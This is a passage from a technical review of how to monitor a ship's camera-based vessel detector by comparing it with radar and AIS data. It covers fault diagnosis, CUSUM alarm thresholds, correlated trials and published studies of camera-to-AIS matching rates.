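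One of the paper's methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. Another allows for unreliable tests by giving each one a probability of catching a fault and a probability of a false alarm. As an illustration for a ship, suppose a comparison has a 90% chance of catching a fault in either sensor, and each healthy sensor has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. The model then gives these chances that a comparison will fail:

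- neither sensor faulty: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975
- one sensor faulty: 1 − 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.905

Now suppose the camera disagrees with both radar and AIS, which agree with each other. The probability of that result depends on which sensor is faulty:

- camera faulty: 0.905 × 0.905 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.74
- radar faulty: 0.905 × 0.0975 × 0.095 ≈ 0.008
- AIS faulty: also about 0.008

The result is about 88 times as likely with a faulty camera as with faulty AIS data. Even if the AIS data were five times as likely as the camera to be faulty before considering this result, the camera would still be the more likely cause, by about 18 to 1.

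These figures help decide which sensor is at fault, but they are less useful for deciding whether any sensor is. A healthy detector sometimes misses a vessel, and that one miss makes the comparisons with both radar and AIS fail. The model treats these as two separate false alarms, so an ordinary miss looks like much stronger evidence of a fault than it is. The disagreement rate over many vessels is a better guide to whether there is a fault. In the model, a comparison is also more likely to fail when both sensors are faulty, but two sensors in heavy rain may miss the same ferry and agree. Antonante and colleagues describe another type of test that can pass when both sensors are faulty, but a pass then gives no warning of the shared failure.

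A later paper, *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), describes a way to estimate how much a detected failure matters. The method builds an alternative version of the scene that could be true if the sensors were wrong, then compares how dangerous the vehicle's planned path would be in the two versions. In tests with the driving simulator NuPlan, its F1 score, which reflects both catching real dangers and avoiding false alarms, was twice that of the best existing method. A ship could use the same idea to rate a missed ferry as more serious if it is crossing ahead than if it is moving away astern.

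### Faults in the ship's own navigation sensors

Comparing a camera with AIS also requires the ship's own position and heading to be right. In *Multiple sensor fault diagnosis for safe navigation of autonomous surface vessels*, Dhyani, van der El and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find faults in the sensors that provide this information. Their method covers satellite positioning (GNSS), the gyrocompass and the inertial measurement unit (IMU), but not cameras, and they tested it only in simulation.

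The scheme puts the sensors into overlapping groups. In the simpler of two examples, GNSS and the gyrocompass form one group, and the gyrocompass and IMU form another. For each group, a mathematical model of the ship predicts the sensor readings from the forces of the propellers and rudders. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, and a residual above its threshold counts as a sign of a fault.

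The thresholds are adaptive, so the software recalculates them as the ship moves. They allow for sensor noise and outside forces such as wind. Dhyani and colleagues designed them to prevent all false alarms, but this works only while the noise and forces stay within the limits they assumed.

A decision table then matches the set of high residuals to possible faults. These are some of its entries for the simpler example:

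| Position residual | Heading residual, GNSS group | Heading residual, IMU group | Velocity residual | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Normal | Normal | GNSS |
| Normal | High | High | Normal | Gyrocompass |
| Normal | Normal | High | High | IMU |
| High | High | High | Normal | Gyrocompass, with or without GNSS |

The last row is ambiguous because a bad heading can also upset the position estimate. This happened in the simulation of a pusher tug with barges in a strong wind, where a gyrocompass fault began at 200 seconds and a GNSS fault at 500 seconds. The residuals crossed their thresholds within about 0.1 seconds each time. The scheme correctly identified the gyrocompass fault, but after the second fault it could not determine whether GNSS had failed too.

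The other example was a 29-metre electric passenger ferry, modelled using data from the real vessel. At 150 seconds, the velocity readings froze at their last values. The scheme detected this 13 seconds later and identified the IMU as faulty, but it couldn't rule out an additional fault in the course measurement. A frozen reading is correct at first and becomes wrong only as the ship's motion changes, which helps explain the delay.

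The barge faults were large, at one to two times the sensor's average reading. A heading error of 1° would be much harder to detect, yet it would still shift every expected position in the image. Dhyani and colleagues leave tests in open sea, with waves and tidal currents, to future work. Their scheme could help rule out a serious navigation fault before anyone suspects the camera, but small heading errors will probably still have to be found by comparing the camera, radar and AIS.

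### When the ship has its own position wrong

The camera and radar measure where other vessels are relative to the ship. AIS and charts give positions in latitude and longitude, so an error in the ship's own position affects every comparison of the camera or radar with them.

Suppose a ship is heading north and its GNSS position is 500 metres too far east. The software will expect a vessel 1 nautical mile dead ahead to be about 15° left of its true bearing, and one 4 nautical miles ahead to be about 4° left. A wrong heading would shift both by the same angle, which distinguishes the two faults. A false position also displaces charted buoys by the same distance and in the same direction as the AIS vessels. If only one vessel is out of place, its own AIS data are the more likely cause.

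The effect on the check depends on how the software matches radar with AIS. With a strict limit on distance, it may find no matching pairs, leaving the monitor with no trials. With a loose limit such as NavEYE's, which can accept positions 1.7 kilometres apart, radar and AIS may still match. If the software then uses the AIS position to search the image, it will search the wrong place and record misses for vessels that the detector has found. It would be safer to use the radar bearing to choose where to search, and AIS to confirm that the vessel exists and supply its size. The radar bearing may be less precise, but it doesn't depend on the ship's position or compass.

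Such position errors can be deliberate. In GNSS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals so that a ship calculates the wrong position. Dagdilelis's *The navigation problem sensor fusion has to solve* proposes looking for an attack's effects across several instruments instead of trying to detect it in one sensor. The work is part of ShippingLab, a Danish project whose test vessel is the GreenHopper, a small harbour ferry in Aalborg with cameras, radar and lidar. The article describes the problem and the approach but reports no test results.

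Sensors on land can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the ship. *Increasing the resilience of MASS remote pilot's situational awareness using land-based sensors* (2025), from the Technical University of Denmark, describes a method that estimates a ship's path from a pair of shore cameras and compares it with the path from the ship's satellite compass. The comparison uses interval analysis, which gives each measurement as a range of possible values. If the shore cameras place a ship 410 to 430 metres from a quay and its own data place it 440 to 445 metres away, the ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them is wrong.

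The researchers tested the method by adding artificial errors to the ship's data. Their results support using shore cameras as an extra check on a ship's position, but don't show how well the method handles real spoofing. The method works only where there are cameras on shore, so it suits ports better than open sea. Its main use here would be to rule out a wrong ship position as the cause of the camera detector's misses.

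### A degraded detector or unsuitable conditions

When the navigation data are correct and the misses clearly come from the camera, the detector may have degraded, or the ship may have entered fog or darkness outside the detector's operational design domain. Measurements of light, visibility and the state of the lens help tell these cases apart.

If the ship's visibility meter shows thick fog, the fog is probably causing the misses. If it shows clear air but the image has lost contrast, the lens or camera is the most likely cause. If the air is clear, the light is good and the image is sharp, the network or its software is more likely to be at fault.

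Distance can also help distinguish haze from a dirty lens. In even haze, contrast falls by the same proportion with each mile. If visibility is 6 nautical miles, meaning that only 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, a ship 1 nautical mile away keeps about 61% of its contrast and one 3 nautical miles away keeps about 22%. A film of salt on the lens reduces contrast for near and far ships alike. The ship's own bow is too close for haze to matter, so if it is in the picture and looks more blurred than usual, that suggests the lens is dirty. Patches of salt also stay in the same part of the image when the ship turns.

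Lighting should be checked independently of the camera. If the detector misses vessels only in the direction of a low sun, the cause is probably glare, and the software can check this by calculating the sun's direction relative to the ship from the time and the ship's position and heading. A light sensor beside the camera can show whether a dark image comes from nightfall or from a wrong exposure setting.

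*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal way to combine such clues, applied to a space robot exploring an asteroid. The software predicts the results of a set of image tests if the camera is healthy, if its sensor is damaged, or if the surroundings make it hard to see. One test compares the number of recognizable points in an image with the number that should be in view. The software then compares its predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each explanation.

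The robot can also turn to get a view that better distinguishes between the explanations. A ship could do something similar by washing the lens. If the detector starts finding vessels again while the visibility and light stay the same, dirt on the lens was probably the cause. If it still misses them, a second camera running the same network could help show whether the fault is in the original camera or the software.

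Han and colleagues assume that only one fault occurs at a time. That is often unrealistic at sea, where the same storm can bring spray, poor visibility and heavy rolling. Washing the lens in such weather might restore only some detections, and the crew would have to wait for better conditions to find out whether the detector itself had degraded.

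## Setting the alarm threshold

Once the software has traced a set of misses to the camera, it checks whether their number exceeds a threshold. That threshold starts from the number of misses the detector makes when it is working normally.

### The normal miss rate

The expected miss rate is one minus the detection probability. Engineers can measure it during commissioning, the trials after installation, when they know the lens is clean, the camera points the right way and the network is the approved version. They should count hits and misses separately by range, vessel size, light and weather, using the same eligibility and matching rules that the monitor will use at sea. If the rules differ, the measured rate will leave out matching errors that later look like misses.

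*Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a detector for a shore camera at a marina, adapted to that marina with 220 labelled images. It found 89.7% of the boats in the test images, so it missed about one in ten. This gives an idea of the miss rate to expect, but the rate on a ship may be quite different because the camera moves and the scenery keeps changing.

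Splitting the count into categories quickly increases the number of trials needed. Four range bands, three vessel sizes, three levels of light and three kinds of weather make 108 combinations. Collecting 100 trials for each would take 10,800 trials, or 90 hours of steady traffic at two trials a minute. Even then, 10 misses in 100 trials are consistent with a true miss rate from about 5.5% to 17%. With 1,000 trials per combination and the same observed miss rate, that range would narrow to between 8% and 12%.

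Fitting a smooth curve through all the data takes fewer trials, because each trial then also provides information about neighbouring conditions. In *Estimating detection and identification probabilities in maritime target acquisition*, Nichols, Judd and colleagues (2013) used a Bayesian method to estimate detection probability as a function of range, along with the uncertainty at each range. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026), a study of maritime surveillance images, relates a detector's accuracy to visibility and concludes that each detector needs its own curve.

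Public images can help with conditions that don't occur during commissioning. *WUTDet* (2026) contains 100,576 images from a shipboard camera, taken by day and night and in glare, fog and rain, with many small, distant ships. Running the detector on them would give a first estimate of how much worse it performs in fog. Its overall performance still has to be measured with the ship's own camera.

### Measuring the excess

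With an expected miss rate *p* for every trial, the software can compare the misses it counts with the misses it should expect:

standardised excess = (observed misses − expected misses) ÷ √(sum of p(1 − p) over the trials)

The formula's denominator is the typical random variation, so an excess of 1 is unremarkable and an excess of 3 is rare. In the earlier example of six misses in 40 trials, the mix of nearby ferries and distant ships at dusk gave 5.5 expected misses with a typical variation of 1.96, so the excess was only 0.26. With nearby ferries alone, the expected number was 2 and the variation was 1.38, so the excess was 2.9.

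Under a bell curve, the chance of an excess of 2.9 or more would be about 1 in 540, but the exact chance is the 1 in 70 given earlier. The bell curve fits poorly when the expected number of misses is this small, so a monitor should calculate the exact chance.

### A fixed window of trials

The simplest alarm rule counts the misses in a fixed number of trials, then starts again. For example, suppose a healthy detector misses 10% of trials and a degraded one misses 40%, as before, and the monitor checks the count after every 20 independent trials. At two trials a minute, each 20-trial window lasts 10 minutes.

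| Misses needed for an alarm | False-alarm chance per window | Chance of catching the degradation in one window | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3% | 95% | 4 hours |
| 6 | 1.1% | 87% | 15 hours |
| 7 | 0.24% | 75% | 70 hours |
| 8 | 0.04% | 58% | 400 hours |

An alarm set at six misses produces between one and two false alarms a day in steady traffic, because each window has a 1.1% chance of a false alarm and there are 144 windows in a day.

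A longer window separates the two cases better. With 40 trials and an alarm at 10 misses, the false-alarm chance falls to 0.5% and the chance of catching the degradation rises to 98%, but each window takes 20 minutes. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off for two monitoring tools on images taken from above. The tools generally detected a change in the images more often with larger windows, but those windows took longer to fill.

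A fixed window also excludes earlier results. Two successive windows with five misses each raise no alarm, although a healthy detector would miss 10 or more out of 40 only about once in 200 such sets.

### A running total

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps that earlier evidence. After each trial, the software adds a score to a running total. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the scores, which compare how likely each result is under the two miss rates:

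- a miss adds ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39
- a hit adds ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41

If the total would fall below zero, the software sets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 7. Between three and four hits cancel one miss. Starting from zero, five misses in a row bring the total to 6.93, so a sixth sets off the alarm.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of such methods, explain how the threshold relates to false alarms and delay. For a threshold of *b*, the average gap between false alarms is at least about e^b trials, which for 7 is about 1,100. That is a cautious minimum, and a direct calculation for these particular scores gives about 9,500. The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per trial once the detector has degraded:

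average gain = 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31

average delay ≈ 7 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 23 trials

At two trials a minute, the guaranteed gap between false alarms is about 9 hours (1,100 trials), the calculated gap is about 80 hours (9,500 trials), and the detection delay is 11 or 12 minutes. The 20-trial window that raises an alarm at six misses takes about 24 trials on average to detect a degradation that starts at a random moment. The CUSUM is about as fast and raises roughly a fifth as many false alarms.

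Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, essentially no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. This holds only if the trials are independent and both assumed miss rates are correct. If the degraded detector actually misses 20% of vessels instead of the assumed 40%, the total tends to fall, because the scores are positive on average only when the miss rate is above about 23%. A doubling of the normal miss rate could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

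A second total, designed for a rise from 10% to 20%, would detect it. A miss would add 0.69 and a hit would subtract 0.12. With a threshold of 7, the average delay would be about 160 trials, or 80 minutes. Running both totals detects both sudden and moderate failures, but it also produces the false alarms from each.

### Why the total stops at zero

Without the floor, a healthy detector's total would fall by about 0.23 per trial. After 1,000 healthy trials it would be −226. If the detector then degraded, the total would take about 750 trials, or more than six hours, to rise to 7. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) describes this problem in charts of surgical results, where a surgeon can "build up credit" before getting worse.

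Steiner and Woodall compared the two kinds of chart in simulations with an expected death rate of 10%. When six patients in a row died just before the hundredth, the CUSUM, which has a floor, was signalling at patient 100 in every run, while a plain total of expected minus observed deaths was signalling in only 32%. They still suggest showing people the plain total, because it is easier to read, and running the CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms. A ship could do the same and show the crew how many more vessels the detector has missed than expected.

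A long average can also be slow to reveal a failure. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares a model's average error since monitoring began with the level measured in calibration. On a ship, after 1,000 healthy trials at a miss rate of 10%, 23 trials at 40% would raise the average to only 10.7%.

### Different scores for easy and hard targets

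So far every trial has had the same expected miss rate. Steiner and Woodall's method allows a different one for each surgical patient, and it carries over directly to vessels. The designers choose a number *R*, the factor by which a degradation multiplies the odds of a miss. Going from 10% to 40% changes the odds from 1 in 9 to 2 in 3, so *R* is 6. The scores are then:

- miss: ln(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp))
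- hit: ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp))

| Trial | Expected miss rate | Miss rate if degraded | Score for a miss | Score for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby ferry in daylight | 5% | 24% | +1.57 | −0.22 |
| Average target | 10% | 40% | +1.39 | −0.41 |
| Distant ship at dusk | 40% | 80% | +0.69 | −1.10 |

Missing a nearby ferry counts more than twice as much as evidence of failure as missing a distant ship at dusk. Detecting the distant ship is strong evidence that the detector is healthy. The alarm threshold is fixed, unlike the adaptive thresholds that Dhyani and colleagues use for navigation sensors.

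Even with these scores, the false-alarm rate still depends partly on the traffic. Wittenberg (2022) studied the same problem in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, using a model fitted to heart operations at a British hospital. A threshold that gave one false alarm per 7,500 patients gave one per 4,342 when the patients were much sicker, although the surgeons were no worse and the scores allowed for each patient's risk. With much healthier patients, it gave one per about 12,400. A ship's false-alarm rate could change in a similar way when it leaves a harbour full of nearby ferries for a coast with small, distant fishing boats.

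A failure also takes longer to detect when the targets are easy. If every trial involved a nearby ferry in daylight, the average delay at a threshold of 7 would be about 34 trials instead of 23.

Designers could set a separate threshold for each kind of water. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used separate CUSUM thresholds for different driving situations to monitor software that predicts the movements of road traffic. These thresholds detected problems sooner than a single threshold did, with no more false alarms.

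### Few ships, few trials

The times above assume two trials a minute. On an ocean crossing with four trials an hour, the average delay of 23 trials becomes nearly six hours. Even if the detector misses every target, the total takes six trials to rise from zero to 7, which is three minutes in busy water and an hour and a half on that crossing.

When no eligible vessels are in range, the total does not change. If the detector fails on an empty sea, the alarm will not sound until it has missed several ships, and missing even the first one could be dangerous. The display should therefore show the time since the last trial and, once that exceeds a set limit, report the detector's condition as unknown.

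Using fewer trials per window doesn't solve this. With five trials and an alarm at three misses, the false-alarm chance is 0.9%, close to that of the 20-trial window. But the chance of catching the degradation falls from 87% to 32%.

### Successive frames are not separate trials

Counting each image of a single ship as a separate trial can cause false alarms, because one brief obstruction can produce many misses in a row. Suppose the camera takes 10 images a second. If a crane hides a ferry for two seconds, the monitor records 20 misses. The CUSUM reaches its threshold after six of them, so the alarm goes off in 0.6 seconds even though the detector is healthy.

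Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that most tracking software wrongly treats each miss as an independent event, when whatever hid an object in one frame is usually still there in the next. In one example from lidar road data, a detector lost a car for three steps and then found it again. Software that assumed independent misses, each with a 5% chance, would have cut the probability that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%. When Motro and Ghosh allowed for misses to persist, the probability fell only to 87.5%.

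Some misses are much shorter. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines cases in which a detector finds an object in one frame, misses it in the next and then finds it again. A monitor that samples single frames would sometimes sample the missed frame and record a miss for a vessel that the detector was otherwise detecting well.

Engineers can use the commissioning recordings to work out how far apart trials should be, by measuring the correlation between results for the same vessel in different frames. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means one result fully determines the other. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is 0.99 and shrinks by the same proportion with each further frame, it falls to about 0.05 after 300 frames, or 30 seconds. One trial per vessel every 30 seconds is then reasonable,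 so a single ship in view provides the two trials a minute assumed above. The 600 frames in that minute contain about as much information as three independent trials.

The monitor can still use the frames in between by grouping them. For each 30-second block, it could record a hit if the detector found the vessel in at least half of the frames. Requiring a detection in only one frame would be too lenient, because a detector that found the vessel in one frame out of 50 would nearly always pass. The designers must also measure the baseline with whichever rule they choose.

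Spacing the trials doesn't help with a vessel that the detector never recognises, such as a fishing boat with an unusual hull. Twenty minutes near that boat would produce 40 misses. One remedy is to count at most five trials per vessel, spread over the time it is in view. Five misses add 6.93 to the total, so one odd boat could not trigger the alarm from zero. This limit also reduces the number of trials, and the ship would need to meet 24 new eligible vessels an hour to keep up two trials a minute.

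Vessels in view at the same time also share the same glare and rain. According to Orca AI, observers in its detector trial on a container ship recorded the scene every 30 minutes in open sea and every 5 minutes in congested areas, making 98 observations of 739 targets. Although the observations were well spaced, each covered more than seven targets on average, all seen in the same conditions, and a ship at anchor could appear in several observations in a row. The 739 targets therefore provide less evidence than 739 independent trials would.

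*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), a study of road-traffic prediction, argues that classical CUSUM fails in city driving because it assumes a steady or known level of random error. Its method models errors as switching between hidden states, then applies a CUSUM rule. A ship's monitor could similarly use one state for ordinary misses and another for short spells of glare. But *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) notes that the mathematics becomes much harder when trials depend on one another. A practical way to check the threshold is to replay long recordings from a healthy detector in their original order and count the alarms, since shuffling the trials would break up the runs of misses that cause false alarms.

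### When the baseline is wrong

Suppose commissioning took place in calm summer weather and gave a miss rate of 10%, but the healthy detector misses 20% on its winter route. The 20-trial window then raises an alarm in one window out of five, or about every 50 minutes. The CUSUM raises one about every 170 trials, or every hour and a half. The crew investigates, finds nothing wrong, resets the total to zero, and soon gets another alarm.

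A real degradation can also cause repeated alarms, but the pattern of misses helps to identify the cause. If all the misses come from one combination, such as small boats in rain, and the detector performs normally elsewhere, the baseline for that combination is probably wrong. Engineers can also run the detector on stored images from commissioning. If the results are the same as before, the network and its software have not changed, which leaves the camera, the lens or the conditions as possible causes.

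Correcting the monitor's baseline is better than raising the threshold until the alarms stop, because a higher threshold delays the alarm for every kind of failure. Larsen and Mathiassen saw the drawback of a similar fix with the radar and lidar on their uncrewed vessel. One of their trackers used the same detection probability everywhere, so they had to let it keep a track through 30 missed updates. This preserved tracks of distant boats that only the radar could detect, but also false tracks from the lidar. The tracker scored 67.5 on HOTA, compared with 81.4 for a different type of tracker that used the right probability for each situation.

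A baseline that is too high causes no such annoyance, so it may go uncorrected for longer. If the monitor expects 20% misses from a detector that normally misses 10%, the detector's miss rate can double before the count looks unusual.

### Estimating detection probability during the voyage

Since no commissioning trial covers every condition, the software could also estimate the detection probability as it runs. Researchers have developed ways to do this for radar and sonar, mainly to stop trackers from losing vessels.

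In *Estimation of Target Detectability for Maritime Target Tracking in the PDA Framework*, Wilthil, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2019) propose two methods for estimating a vessel's detection probability, which can change slowly or suddenly, for example with the sea state or as the vessel turns. One method counts the sensor reports that fall inside the gate around the vessel's predicted position. If reports keep appearing there, the vessel is probably easy to detect. The other method uses how well each report fits the prediction to estimate jointly whether the vessel exists and whether the sensor can currently detect it. Both methods did significantly better than earlier trackers of the same family.

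In the doctoral thesis *Maritime Target Tracking with Varying Sensor Performance*, Wilthil (2019) developed three estimation methods as part of a radar tracking system for uncrewed vessels and verified the results in simulations and full-scale experiments.

Papa, Braca and colleagues, in *Multisensor Adaptive Bayesian Tracking under Time-Varying Target Detection Probability*, estimate each sensor's detection probability along with a vessel's position and speed. At each scan, their software allows the probability to drift a little, then gives more weight to the values that best explain the new reports. It keeps the probability at or above a set minimum because, at zero, a vessel that the sensor cannot detect would be indistinguishable from no vessel.

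In one simulation, two sensors scanned every 40 seconds. Their detection probability was 0.9 for the first 30 scans, then fell to 0.3. A tracker that kept assuming 0.9 treated the misses as evidence that the vessel had gone, and lost it after scan 36. The adaptive tracker kept tracking the vessel until scan 64, four scans after it actually disappeared.

Papa and colleagues also tracked a real ship, the *Höegh London*, with two radars on the Italian coast, using its AIS positions as the reference. The adaptive tracker reconstructed the whole path, while the fixed one left gaps. They describe their live probability estimates as quite noisy when the true probability was low. None of these tests used a camera, but the same reasoning applies to cameras.

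An adaptive tracker can hide a failure from the monitor because its estimate adjusts to the detector's new miss rate. Suppose the expected miss rate comes from the last 40 trials, and the detector's rate jumps from 10% to 40%. After another 40 trials, the estimate has also reached about 40%. The expected count for the next 40 trials is then 16 misses, the actual count is about 16, and there is no excess to trigger an alarm. The monitor might have raised an alarm while the estimate was catching up, but a slow failure could go completely undetected. If salt on the lens adds one percentage point a day to the miss rate, the expected rate rises with it, and no single day looks unusual.

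The software therefore needs two figures. The tracker can use the live estimate, which helps it keep tracking vessels that the camera often misses. The monitor should use the commissioning baseline for the current conditions, and only engineers should change that baseline, after confirming that the camera is working properly. A growing gap between the two figures is a warning that the camera may be failing.

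### Weighing delay against false alarms

The acceptable delay depends on what a missed vessel can lead to. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A check that needs 23 trials would be too slow there. Ships usually have longer, but a ship at 15 knots still covers almost 3 nautical miles during the 11-minute delay. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by twice that distance.

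The overall miss rate also doesn't show how long each gap between detections lasts. In the driving simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided collisions more often as the share of successful detections rose, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much greater effect. A ship's software should therefore alert the crew when the detector keeps missing one close vessel on a collision course, without waiting for the CUSUM.

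False alarms use up the crew's time and trust. Wittenberg notes that too many of them often make people less willing to accept a monitoring system. The average gap between them is easier to judge as a chance per watch. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, which makes the conversion simple. With an average gap of 9,500 trials, the chance of at least one false alarm in a four-hour watch of 480 trials is:

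1 − e^(−480 ÷ 9,500) ≈ 5%

Raising the CUSUM threshold by 1 multiplies the average time between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds only about 3 trials to the delay in detecting a real failure. Raising it from 7 to 9 would lengthen the time between false alarms from 80 hours to nearly 600, and the detection delay from about 11 minutes to 14 or 15.

To decide whether that is worthwhile, the designers also need to estimate how often the detector degrades, which also affects how likely an alarm is to be true. If it degrades once in 2,000 hours of steady traffic, a threshold of 7 would produce about 25 false alarms for each real failure, and a threshold of 9 would produce between three and four. The higher threshold is better if 3 more minutes of undetected failure do less harm than the 20 or so extra false alarms. That is probably the case when an officer is keeping a lookout on the bridge. With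 nobody on the bridge, those 3 minutes could decide whether there is a collision, so the lower threshold may be worth the extra alarms.

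## How often the check raises false alarms and misses real failures

Nobody appears to have published how often this kind of monitor raises false alarms on a ship in service, or what share of real failures it catches. The rates in the last section came from calculations that assumed independent trials and a correct baseline. The closest real measurements are of how well a camera detector performs on a ship and how often software can match vessels on camera with AIS.

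The best figures from a ship come from the detector trial between Italy and Malta. Orca AI's *Lloyd's Register live trial confirms AI detection gains at sea* reports that 94% of the detector's detections were real targets (its precision). If that figure covers the same observations as the 98.6% detection rate given earlier, the detector made about 47 false detections. Staff from Lloyd's Register, the classification society that ran the trial, compared the detector's output with radar, AIS and their own view from the ship. Of the 98 observations, 63% took place in congested conditions, with up to 45 targets at once. Because people did the matching, the trial suggests how rarely a healthy detector misses a vessel, but it doesn't show how many extra misses the matching software would add.

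*When appearance and motion disagree* gives a false-alarm rate of 4.9%, but the rate is for a simulated shore system that checks whether a vessel moves like the type of boat it appears to be.

### The Hamburg count

The most detailed count of mismatches comes from a shore camera. For *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data*, researchers at the University of Hamburg photographed vessels on the river Elbe and automatically matched them with AIS data. They then checked by hand what had happened to each of the 581 vessels in 500 randomly chosen images.

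| Result | Cause | Vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct match | | 410 (70.6%) |
| Wrong match | The vessel had no AIS data, so the software used another vessel's | 9 |
| Wrong match | The software preferred the wrong pair | 9 |
| Wrong match | Confusion between a group of joined vessels and one of its members | 4 |
| Wrong match | A false camera detection | 2 |
| No match | The detector found the vessel, but it had no usable AIS data | 139 |
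| No match | The vessel had AIS, but the detector missed it | 3 |
| No match | The vessel had both, but the software rejected the pair | 3 |
| No match | The vessel had neither | 2 |

A monitor that counted every vessel without a match as a disagreement would record 147 disagreements, or 25% of the vessels. In 139 of these cases the detector had worked correctly and only the AIS data were missing, so the monitor would mostly be measuring how many boats on the Elbe lacked usable AIS. It might raise false alarms on any sunny weekend when many pleasure boats were out.

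The result is very different if the monitor starts from the AIS vessels and looks for those without a camera detection. About 431 of the 581 vessels had usable AIS data, and the software found no match for six of them (1.4%). The detector had missed three of the six. It had found the other three, but the software wrongly rejected the matches. Six cases are too few to reliably estimate the share of apparent misses that are matching errors. The two false detections that the software paired with real vessels may each have hidden another miss.

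The figure of 139 is probably too high for a ship. The researchers collected only Class A messages, so they counted a yacht with a working Class B set as having no AIS. They did the same for any vessel that had reported no heading or whose messages the researchers' receiver had missed. A ship that receives both classes would find usable AIS data for more of the same traffic.

The conditions were also easier than at sea. The camera stood on land, and the vessels were mostly side-on and 150 to 400 metres away. The detector, a general-purpose network trained on everyday photographs, scored 80.5% on a common detection measure for moving vessels, but only 58.8% when the researchers included moored and partly hidden ones. Moored ships often keep broadcasting AIS, so a monitor that counts them will probably record more misses even when the detector is working properly.

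The Hamburg figures leave out a common cause of false misses, which is one vessel completely hiding another. The researchers started with the vessels they could see in the images, so a ship that AIS reported but that was completely hidden behind a ferry was not among the 581.

### What other match rates measure

The Hamburg researchers compare their 70.6% with rates of between 74.3% and 81.4% in four earlier studies, but these rates depend heavily on which vessels each study counted. The Hamburg rate rises to 95% when the 150 vessels without usable AIS data are excluded. Liu and colleagues got 83% with the NavEYE system on a ship, but they counted only pairs that people had already confirmed, so missing AIS data could not lower their result. It is therefore fairer to compare their 83% with Hamburg's 95%, although the Hamburg camera had the advantage of being on shore, where it was nearly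 still and the ships were a few hundred metres away.

One of the four earlier studies, *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications* (Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues, 2023), also came from Hamburg. It used public webcams along the Elbe and matched 74.8% of vessels correctly, or 85.1% with fixed cameras alone. The panning cameras did worse, partly because the software had to work out from each image which way the camera was pointing. A ship's camera also turns constantly, but a gyrocompass can measure the turn.

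The webcam images came from daylight hours in winter. The researchers used the detector and AIS to remove images that seemed to contain no ships, which also removed images with raindrops covering the lens, poor light or heavy fog. The match rate could be much lower than 74.8% in those conditions, which are when a ship most needs the check.

AIS coverage looked much worse on another river. *Machine Learning for IWT Ship Traffic Analysis (Object Detection vs. AIS Data)* (Vadachennimalai Selvaraj, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared AIS data with video from a fixed camera at Rees, on the Rhine. The video covered six hours on each of three days. A manual count found 83, 66 and 48 passing vessels, but the AIS data for those days contained only 20, 21 and 35. Even perfect matching would probably have left much of the traffic without an AIS record. It is unclear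 from the thesis whether the missing vessels failed to transmit or the data service failed to record them.

The thesis reports 126 matches over the three days, but many of these must be wrong because the software matched vessels by time alone. It could pair a vessel on camera with any other vessel whose AIS reports spanned that time. On the first day, a single AIS vessel whose reports spanned more than an hour and a half accounted for 25 of the 34 matches. The third day's totals are also inconsistent, since 62 vessels and 44 matches should leave 18 unmatched, but the thesis gives 32. Its match rates therefore can't show how well a monitor would work. The shortage of AIS vessels is more informative because it doesn't depend on the matching.

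### Wrong positions and false identities

An error in a vessel's expected position can make the software record a miss even though the detector has found the vessel. Liu and colleagues measured such errors by putting a GPS logger on a ferry and comparing its track with the positions their own ship got from AIS and radar. The root-mean-square error was about 87 metres for AIS and 215 metres for radar.

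These errors are much larger than the 10 metres assumed for AIS when calculating the gate. If the whole 87 metres lay across the line of sight, it would shift a vessel 1 nautical mile away by 74 pixels in the NavEYE image, putting it outside the gate, which extends 55 pixels to either side. The extra error may come from old AIS reports. Designers should therefore base the gate on errors measured aboard the ship rather than on the accuracy of satellite positioning alone.

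Losing AIS briefly can also move the expected position. Liu and colleagues simulated this with their recorded data. When the software switched straight from combined radar and AIS to radar alone, the ferry's plotted position jumped by 210 metres, or up to 178 pixels at 1 nautical mile. Blending the old track gradually into the new one cut the jump to 23 metres.

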